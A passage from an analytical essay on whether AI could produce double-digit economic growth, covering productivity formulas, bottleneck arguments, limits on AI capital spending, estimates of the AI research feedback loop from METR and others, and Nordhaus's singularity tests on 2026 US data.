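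|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% | 2037–2084 |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 |
| 20% | 6% | None |

The general pattern is more useful than the dates, which depend on the model's fast AI progress and deserve little weight. The model allows almost half a century of double-digit growth if 5 percent of the work is left to people, and none if 80 percent is. Someone who expects single-digit growth for the next few decades therefore has to argue that AI will leave much of the economy's work to people, or that it will take over slowly.

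### One formula, very different forecasts

Forecasts for the next ten years often use a simpler calculation, which Liang Jie (2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, traces to a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Daron Acemoglu, 2024) predicts that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over a decade. *AI and Growth* (Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, 2024) questions some of his inputs and arrives at about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's annual rate.

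Price of Thinking's *Productivity growth* lists Acemoglu's main inputs. About a fifth of tasks are exposed to AI, businesses can profitably automate about a quarter of those within the decade, and the average saving is 27 percent. Multiplying these figures gives about 1.35 percent. His result is about half that because AI saves only labour costs, which make up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks.

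At least two inputs must differ to produce a tenfold gap. Raising the share of exposed tasks from 20 percent to 100 percent would only multiply the result by five, and the other inputs have even less room to rise. In the table below, the Aghion and Bunel column shows an illustrative combination of inputs that gives their result, not their own list. The last column shows a more optimistic forecast from Cunningham's (2025) collection, *Forecasts of AI growth extended*.

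| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel's result (illustration) | Forecast collected by Cunningham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Profitable to automate within ten years | 23% | 80% | 100% |
| Saving or productivity gain | 27% | 27% | 30% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53% | 53% | Left out |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.9% | 18% |
| Gain per year | 0.07% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

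Leaving out labour's share is reasonable if businesses add machines and buildings as their workers become more productive. The 18 percent then includes the extra capital's contribution to output, whereas Acemoglu's figure measures TFP alone.

Evidence since 2024 mostly favours larger inputs than Acemoglu used. His 27 percent saving came from early experiments with chatbots in writing and customer support. METR's estimate that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output implies a saving of over 50 percent, though in a single occupation. Acemoglu's figure for profitable automation came from a study of computer vision and is weak evidence about agents that write software. According to the Korea Times article, its author's research group at Oxford considers up to 50 percent of British and American jobs vulnerable to automation. That estimate counts jobs, so it isn't directly comparable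 with Acemoglu's estimate that a fifth of tasks are exposed. These figures don't show whether AI has affected the productivity statistics.

Even extreme inputs to this formula barely produce double-digit growth. If AI eliminated all labour costs within ten years, total costs would fall by 53 percent and the same resources would produce 2.1 times as much. That would add just under eight percentage points to annual growth. Sustained growth well above 10 percent needs something the formula leaves out, such as machines that build more machines or research that speeds itself up. Acemoglu's low figure is therefore evidence about the size of AI's first effects, but it doesn't test whether a feedback loop would follow.

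### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas apply the bottleneck argument to the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent growth a more reasonable baseline than double-digit growth, but they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. Moll has also bet that American GDP per person will not grow by 15 percent in any year through 2033.

Their baseline is a large acceleration, and growth would not reach it immediately. GDP would double in fifteen years at a constant growth rate of 4.7 percent. If growth instead started at 2 percent and climbed evenly, it would have to reach 7.5 percent in the fifteenth year for GDP to double in the same time. Under their baseline, growth could be approaching double digits by the early 2040s.

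They list five assumptions and argue that double-digit growth requires all of them. The first is fast automation across the whole economy. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano, an economist, gives an example of a possible obstacle. AI may invent any number of compounds against cancer, but each one still has to go through years of clinical trials and regulatory approval.

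Trials delay growth if hospitals can run more of them, and cap it if hospitals cannot. If each trial takes eight years but hospitals can run ten times as many, all the extra drugs arrive eight years late. If hospitals cannot run more trials, the extra compounds wait in a queue. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and the pace of automation, and concluded that these do not decisively rule it out. Moll and Imas could accept that conclusion, since a 15-year delay is enough to make their own claim correct. Full automation is also unnecessary in Epoch AI's model, where growth above 30 percent requires AI to do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

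Moll and Imas's second assumption is that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. This is Baumol's argument again, and they mention three kinds of output that could attract the money instead:

- Messy jobs, which machines cannot yet do reliably. These delay growth until machines improve.
- Relational goods, which people value because a person provides them. A patient may want a human nurse even if a robot is as competent. Better machines don't help here, so this obstacle could hold down measured growth for good.
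- Scarce physical inputs such as land. These leave room for very fast growth as long as their share of income stays small. If production cannot do without them and nothing replaces them, their share rises and they limit output itself.

Erdil and Besiroglu also find the objection about production bottlenecks indecisive. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* goes further and argues that AI capable of all cognitive work could soon do physical work too, because the machinery would be fairly easy to build. That would remove many of the messy jobs as bottlenecks, but not the jobs for which customers want a human being.

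The third assumption is that someone buys the output and firms invest to produce it. Ghosts of Electricity's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who expects job losses and falling spending to reinforce each other and end in economic decline.

However, businesses could also buy the extra output and use it to expand. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models an economy that holds consumption constant and puts all of its growth into building more productive capacity. In this model, energy production cannot double in the first two years after full automation because the industries that make capital goods are too small, but it could double within about four years, which is equivalent to 19 percent a year. The small size of these industries therefore delays rapid growth but does not prevent it. A lack of customers is a more serious objection. Investors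 have no reason to build factories unless they expect someone to want the products eventually, and the reinvestment loop stops without their investment.

The fourth assumption is that AI does not cause incidents, such as cyberattacks, that destroy economic value. Jones makes the related point that damage to one weak link can disable the whole chain, and he worries about AI helping someone hack the financial system or a virology lab. For growth, the trend in the damage matters more than its size. If attacks began to destroy 5 percent of output every year, growth would drop by about five points in the first year and then return to its previous rate from a lower level of output. Attacks would keep growth down only if the damage kept rising or if fear of them stopped firms from using AI.

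The fifth assumption is that AI will cause explosive technological progress by automating research. But research has weak links too, including the supply of computing power for experiments, and Jones and Tonetti include such links in their simulations. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that an expanding AI workforce would restore increasing returns. If they are right, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would only slow the acceleration, whereas a loop strength below one would block it.

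Double-digit growth probably doesn't require this fifth and last assumption. Trammell and Korinek's fully automated economy can grow by 20 percent a year without any technological progress. AI Frontiers also assumes no new technologies and still finds that physical output would double roughly every year once machines do all the work. The assumption is therefore necessary only if automation is incomplete. Because the assumptions depend on one another in this way, multiplying their separate probabilities would give the wrong overall probability.

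### How long spending on AI can outgrow the economy

Arithmetic also limits the reinvestment loop. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, puts the increase in these companies' capital spending over the previous year at 77 percent. Powell, in *Oh Jensen! Thermoeconomics of the AI Bubble*, reports that spending by the largest technology companies rose from about $130 billion in 2023 to an estimated $730 billion in 2026. This is an average increase of 78 percent a year, so the 2026 increase is not unusual.

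For comparison, Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that in Anthropic's modest scenario, American GDP reaches $34.1 trillion (at 2025 prices) in 2030. The table assumes GDP growth of 2 percent a year before and after 2030 and does not adjust the spending figures for inflation.

| Year | Capital spending at 77% growth | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
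| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 7% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 21% |
| 2032 | $22.3 trillion | 63% |
| 2033 | $39.5 trillion | 109% |

Spending would pass GDP in a little under seven years. The trend would become hard to sustain much earlier, because by 2030 four companies would be spending more than 20 percent of GDP, which is Jones and Tonetti's figure for all investment in the economy.

Faster economic growth would not keep GDP ahead of capital spending for long. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP reaches $44.4 trillion in 2030 and grows by 15 percent a year. If GDP kept growing at that rate, capital spending would still overtake it in 2034, about a year and a half later than in the table. The companies also build data centres abroad and can draw on savings from the whole world, but even an economy four times the size of America's would delay this by only about two and a half years.

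Spending growth must therefore slow sharply, probably within four or five years. This blocks one route to acceleration, in which AI companies take a larger share of the economy's resources each year, but it does not cap the level of GDP. Once their share stops rising, they can double their spending only if the economy doubles, so the strength of the loop depends on how much each additional dollar of AI investment adds to GDP.

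The number of AI workers can grow faster than the budget that pays for them. If the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year, a constant budget buys 43 percent more of it each year, and more efficient software lets the same chips do more work. The rapid expansion of the AI workforce, Erdil and Besiroglu's remaining driver, can therefore continue after spending levels off. It would then depend on continued progress in chips and algorithms, so the argument again depends on the strength of the research loop.

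## How strong the AI research loop is now

In both optimists' and sceptics' models, growth accelerates by itself once a loop's strength passes one. The two sides first disagree about how close AI research is to that point. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the loop was still too weak to sustain an acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger. They call their estimate very rough, and changing a single input can reverse the result.

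### The calculation

The estimate multiplies three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × research gain from more capable AI × capability gain from better algorithms

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency triples when developers need only a third as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it triples about once a year. Research effort combines staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort also triples every year. The return to research is then ln 3 / ln 3, or 1, which means that 1 percent more research effort raises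 algorithmic efficiency by 1 percent in the long run.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). They assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as multiplying compute by the same factor, so tripling algorithmic efficiency would add 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points.

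Nobody has measured how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how large this gain would have to be:

1 × gain per ECI point × 6.5 > 1, so gain per ECI point > 1/6.5 = 0.15

The loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

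For comparison, they use a staff survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 alongside its model Claude Mythos Preview. Engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent, studies had found no clear gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent. Multiplying this by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56. For the loop strength to reach one, productivity would have had to increase almost twelvefold over those 16 points.

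### How easily the result changes

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. These cover the whole process of building a model, while the threefold rate covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The table shows their calculation repeated with other rates of progress and smaller productivity gains. METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

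| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 3.5-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.18 |

With a fourfold productivity gain, the loop strength exceeds one if algorithms improve more than about sevenfold a year. The tenfold estimate would therefore put it above one and reverse the published conclusion.

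The 1.18 may be too high because it combines a newer, faster rate of progress with an older growth rate for research effort. If research effort grew 3.7-fold a year instead of threefold, the result would fall back to one. Research effort may well have grown that fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

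The tenfold rate also fits poorly with the 6.5 points. Together they imply that better algorithms alone add 15 ECI points a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which would add about 10 more, for a total of about 25. But Opus 4.8 came out more than a year after 3.7 Sonnet and scored only 16 points higher. Threefold algorithmic progress would bring the total to about 17 points a year, which is much closer to the actual gain. If algorithms really do improve tenfold a year, each improvement probably adds fewer points than assumed in the calculation.

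A loop strength slightly above one would not guarantee an explosion either. In one of Ord's examples, a technology at level *A* improves by *A* × ln *A* per year. Its loop strength is 1 + 1/ln *A*, which is 1.2 when *A* is about 150 and 1.1 when *A* is about 22,000. Progress accelerates forever, but the loop strength keeps falling towards one and *A* never becomes infinite.

### Errors in the fourfold figure

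Engineers' own estimates are a poor measure of productivity, because people find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size, its coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

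Even an accurate answer would cover only the engineers' own work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour's share of research is also a third, a fourfold gain for labour multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, under the Cobb-Douglas formula. The loop strength would then be only 0.19.

Other errors make the loop strength estimate of 0.56 too low. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR found in 2025 that AI made experienced software developers less productive. If early coding agents had also made Anthropic's engineers a fifth less productive, the gain since then would be fivefold and the loop strength would be 0.65.

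More importantly, 9 percent is an average over all 16 points. Slight improvements to an early chatbot were of little use to a research laboratory, while a slightly better coding agent might save days of work. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of them would have raised productivity by 17 percent, and the current loop strength would be 1.13. The loop may therefore have already crossed the threshold, even though the average is below it.

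Spending provides a check that doesn't depend on surveys. The more AI contributes to research, the more a company that spends efficiently will spend on running it. Cunningham and colleagues show that the research gain per ECI point should then equal the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3, which measures how much one ECI point is worth compared with running more copies of the model. If the factor is 0.3, AI would need to account for about half of all research spending before the loop sustained itself, while at 0.15 even 100 percent would not quite be enough.

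No laboratory publishes its share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments. If it is 10 percent, the loop strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. But the factor comes from a 2023 study, and newer models may make better use of each ECI point. The check supports a loop strength below one but is too uncertain to establish it.

### Whether better research keeps paying off

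A return to research of 1 is high compared with the wider economy, where Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about one third. They studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors and found that steady progress needed ever more research effort. Even when ideas get harder to find, the return can be well above 1 if progress is fast enough compared with the growth in research effort, as it is in their data on computer chips.

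Estimates for AI itself are higher than the 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Using these instead of 1 raises the loop strength from 0.56 to between 0.68 and 1.07.

Chan and colleagues focus mainly on what would happen if AI did all the research. If the fourfold figure is right, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms now raises research effort by about 0.56 percent. With full automation, it would raise research effort by about 1 percent, and the loop strength would equal the return to research. They calculate that if this return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Their forecast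 is therefore compatible with a weak loop today. It depends on how soon AI can do the remaining research and on whether the historical return continues.

Computing power is a possible bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If AI made researchers abundant while the number of chips stayed the same, many of the extra researchers might have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

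Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily laboratories can substitute between researchers and computing power. They compared changes in their relative price with changes in how much of each the laboratories used. If computing power is a good substitute for researchers, a fall in its price should lead laboratories to use much more of it and relatively fewer researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the results were inconclusive.

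The strength of the AI research loop depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers must test ideas at close to the final model's size, a fixed stock of chips can run fewer tests as models grow. Chan and colleagues think the limited data would then rule out an explosion driven by software alone. But researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI might make those predictions more reliable. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be subjective, but they would directly address how much staff and computing power limit progress.

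### Algorithms that need larger computers

The 6.5-point figure comes from increases in computing power, and better algorithms may not have the same effect. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some discoveries help much more when a developer also has more computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show why this matters. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *T* training compute, and suppose capability equals *T* times the smaller of the two. With *T* at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* to 1,000 adds nothing more. If *T* then doubles to 20, capability rises to 400. Automated research could make rapid discoveries here, but most of them would not raise capability until more chips were available.

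If new algorithms mainly help large models, the loop would be weaker, because self-sustaining acceleration has to continue with a fixed amount of computing power. But laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large models simply because they were building large models. University researchers, who have fewer chips, already look for methods that work well at a small scale. An AI company that could no longer add chips would have a strong reason to do the same.

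Experiments with AI agents also show mixed returns. METR asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train in the shortest time. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent improvement. The agents' first improvements cost less, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that paying for more agent time currently adds little, although the agents' results come from a single run.

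Agents did much better in a test by Anthropic in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine of them worked on an open-ended AI safety problem for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the starting result and the target, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. Both tasks had a numerical score that showed the agents whether an idea had worked, which much research lacks.

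### What the laboratories report

Anthropic publishes a more direct measure of automation, the share of its research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to Chan and colleagues. The company says Claude "leads" this work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

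If 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also assists with the other 74 percent, or smaller, if the automated tasks had rarely caused delays. The rise from 1 to 26 percent shows rapid automation, but it isn't enough to tell how much sooner the next model will arrive.

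The best evidence on that question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for this speedup as 1.3 to 3 times.

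METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times after adding newer models that Anthropic had not released. That was faster than Anthropic's published estimates, which thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives as at least 1.5 times with Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times with Claude Haiku 5.5. METR also reviewed the company's August risk report and found that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

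METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the doubling. It attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance but says this share is very uncertain. A new method could also have sped up progress without any loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance mattered more in late 2025.

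A doubling of pace is also possible with a loop strength below one. Suppose staff and computing power keep growing at their usual rates. A loop with a strength of 0.5 turns each gain into a further gain half as large, then another a quarter as large, and so on. These add up to twice the original gain, so progress eventually settles at

new pace = old pace / (1 − loop strength)

A pace of 1.9 times corresponds to a loop strength of 0.47, or 0.42 if AI caused only 80 percent of the acceleration. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to loop strengths of 0.23 to 0.67. The loop strength of 0.56 from the fourfold survey would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast, so the two estimates agree fairly well. But they are not fully independent, because Cunningham works at METR.

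These conversions assume that the loop had no effect before October 2025 and that the pace has stopped rising. If either assumption is wrong, the loop is stronger than these conversions indicate. A loop with a strength above one would also double the pace of progress before raising it further. To distinguish that from a weaker loop, METR would have to find out whether the pace levels off while staff and computing power grow as before. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but said it had little confidence in that judgement.

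Anthropic's staff believe the gains are much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, twice the figure they gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. At the 15 percent threshold, productivity doubles with every 4.5 ECI points, so these answers would imply a self-sustaining loop if the internal model scores less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought in informal polls. A large gain for individual employees also does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

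The doubling depends on how METR analysed the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different methods give speed-ups ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

Outsiders can't resolve these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. The public models alone show much less acceleration, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. No outside group has published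 a comparable study of OpenAI or Google.

METR's result is still hard to reconcile with the view that AI makes no difference to AI research. It implies a loop strength well above zero and, on the simplest reading, about a half. The evidence does not show that the loop would keep accelerating if the supply of chips and researchers stopped growing.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, which are also the tasks that matter most for improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with research on algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the rest of the economy. The research loop requires only narrow capabilities.

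Progress can be faster when a computer can check an answer within seconds. An AI system can, for example, try thousands of changes to a training program, keep those that work and learn from the results. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where feedback is slower, more expensive and less reliable. Companies may also lack data on how people do less clearly defined work, such as negotiating a contract or managing a building site, and better algorithms would not supply all of it.

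Suppose that each 1 percent improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.2 percent, but reduces the effect of the next 1 percent improvement on broad capabilities by 0.3 percent. Once algorithms are ten times as efficient, they improve 10^0.2, or about 1.6, times as fast as at the start, but each improvement adds only 10^−0.3, or about half, as much to broad capabilities. Broad capabilities therefore grow about 20 percent more slowly than at the start, even though AI research is still accelerating.

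GDP could respond even less than broad capabilities, because firms would still need to adopt the systems and buy any equipment the systems require. Davidson and colleagues' network model also shows software research having the largest effect when automation reaches other fields as well.

Narrow and broad capabilities are unlikely to be completely separate. Software and mathematics are useful well beyond AI laboratories, so rapid progress in them would raise some output directly. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that narrow progress might become broad quite suddenly if AI researchers discovered a method that lets models learn new jobs from a few examples, as people do. Without such a discovery, AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms for years while its effect on GDP remained modest.

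## Whether the loop shows in economic data

Gains in what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities may not reach the wider economy. Self-reinforcing growth requires output to rise because the economy has become more productive, not just because spending on data centres has increased. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, worked out which statistics should change if such growth were approaching.

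### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines a singularity as the point at which growth passes 20 percent a year. The two inputs in his model are a fixed amount of labour and information capital (computers, software and the like), which improves by 10 percent a year. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the pace of innovation never changes in this model, so there is no research loop. Growth accelerates because people reinvest part of their output in information capital, which replaces labour fairly easily (Nordhaus sets the elasticity of substitution at 1.25). If the elasticity were below one, the fixed supply of labour would limit output and growth would fade.

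Once information capital does nearly all the work,

growth of output = rate of improvement + share of output saved × output per unit of capital.

Suppose people save 20 percent of output, capital initially produces half its own value each year, and output per unit of capital rises 10 percent a year. Saving then adds 10 percent to the capital stock in the first year, so output grows by 20 percent. Output per unit of capital doubles about every seven years, which raises growth to 30 percent after seven years and 50 percent after fourteen. In Nordhaus's full simulation, growth takes about 70 years to exceed the range of the chart. Wages eventually rise very fast too, even though labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

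He ran six tests on American data up to about 2015.

| Measure | What an approaching singularity should do to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Must be above one | Ambiguous: close to one |
| Productivity growth | Rises | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s, and TFP grew 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Positive: up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
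| Capital relative to output | Rises ever faster | Negative: slowly falling |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Positive, but slow |
| Productivity growth outside information industries | Rises, if official figures miss gains within those industries | Negative |

Two of Nordhaus's six tests were weakly positive. Nordhaus extended the trends in those two and estimated that the singularity was about a century or more away. Overcoming Bias counts the other four as rejected, although the elasticity result was ambiguous.

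However, extending a straight line is a poor way to predict when growth will accelerate. Growth in Nordhaus's simulation looks ordinary for decades before it accelerates, and the elasticity could change as machines become able to do more kinds of work. The tests are better at detecting an acceleration that has already begun than at ruling out a later one.

### The same tests in 2026

Productivity growth has recovered from its low rate in the 2010s but is not accelerating. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) covers American businesses outside farming.

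| Period | Annual growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Average since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The best year for productivity growth was 2024, before Anthropic released its first coding agent. Output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment, so an investment boom can raise it without any gain in total factor productivity.

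In the third quarter of 2026 alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, faster than over the year as a whole. That figure predates an upward revision of 0.9 percentage points to GDP growth. If the whole revision comes from the businesses the productivity figure covers, which produce about 76 percent of GDP, and hours worked stay the same, the quarterly rate rises to about 4.8 percent and growth over the year to about 2.4 percent. A single quarter at that pace is weak evidence, because productivity growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter.

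Capital's share of income is still rising, as Nordhaus's test requires. Labour received 53.0 percent of these businesses' output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47 percent for everything else. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital's share reaches 80 percent. At the trend he used, 0.47 points a year, the share would take another 70 years to reach that level. Reaching it in 20 years would require a rise of 1.65 points a year. The share was rising long before today's AI, for reasons that Nordhaus said economists did not understand well.

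Information capital is taking a larger share of new investment. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent, with information processing equipment up 37.4 percent and software up 9.6 percent. Part of the shift comes from weakness elsewhere. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that construction of business structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that spending on other equipment has barely risen in two years. Investment is growing almost four times as fast as GDP, so capital may also begin to rise relative to output, but a few quarters of investment change the total stock only slightly.

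Computer prices have recently risen, contrary to the assumption in Nordhaus's model that each dollar buys more and more computing. The National Memo reports that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, after falling for decades until the AI boom. If that lasted a year, the same budget would buy about 12 percent less equipment. Buyers are ordering more despite the higher prices, so they evidently expect AI to be valuable. But the price rise suggests that chip supply is limiting the reinvestment loop.

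### What building data centres adds to GDP

GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). To see how much of that growth came from AI investment, one has to deduct imported equipment. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding exports to spending by households, businesses and government, then subtracting imports, because the spending includes goods made abroad. If a company buys $100 of servers and $80 of their value comes from Taiwan, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $80 and GDP rises by $20.

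Analysts at the firm Euler estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter growth. Most of the same equipment also counts as investment, and the two entries cancel out, so the estimate doesn't support the conclusion in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ* (2026) that AI investment is holding growth back. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) compares the two directly and finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, so the net contribution was close to zero.

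This calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which has to happen in the United States. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that data-centre construction reached a record annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly twice the figure a year earlier. That is roughly a third of 1 percent of GDP, and the increase of about $50 billion added less than 0.2 percentage points to growth over the year. Construction adds to GDP growth only while it is increasing, so if it stayed at $105 billion, it would add nothing to next year's growth.

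AI also affects spending indirectly. The National Memo argues that wages are growing too slowly to explain the strong rise in consumer spending, and that richer households are probably spending gains from the stock market. This spending can raise GDP for a while, but a fall in share prices could reverse the increase. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) attributes most of the pick-up in growth from the second quarter, as first estimated, to inventories, which are goods firms have produced but not sold. None of these sources of growth requires AI to have made anyone more productive.

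### From faster work to more output

A productivity effect should appear first in software, since AI is unusually good at writing code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

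If coding is only part of the work, releases should grow less than code. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, 2.8 times the code and 1.3 times the releases imply that coding makes up about a quarter of what a release requires (2.8^0.25 ≈ 1.3). The rest might be deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to agree on it. The missing downloads are more worrying for optimists, because software that nobody uses adds nothing to output. But it can take time for people to start using new programs, and download counts leave out software that companies write for themselves.

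Most executives have not noticed an effect on their companies either. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, yet more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year, which is far from explosive growth. This is only a forecast, and executives may find small changes in productivity as hard to judge as Anthropic's engineers do.

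The US Census Bureau finds much lower use. The share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Part of the gap arises because the Census figure counts each firm once, and most American firms are small. At this pace, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. Even large productivity gains among users would barely show in total output yet. If AI made a fifth of the economy 10 percent more productive, total output would rise by about 2 percent, or half a percentage point a year over four years.

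### Why a delay would be normal

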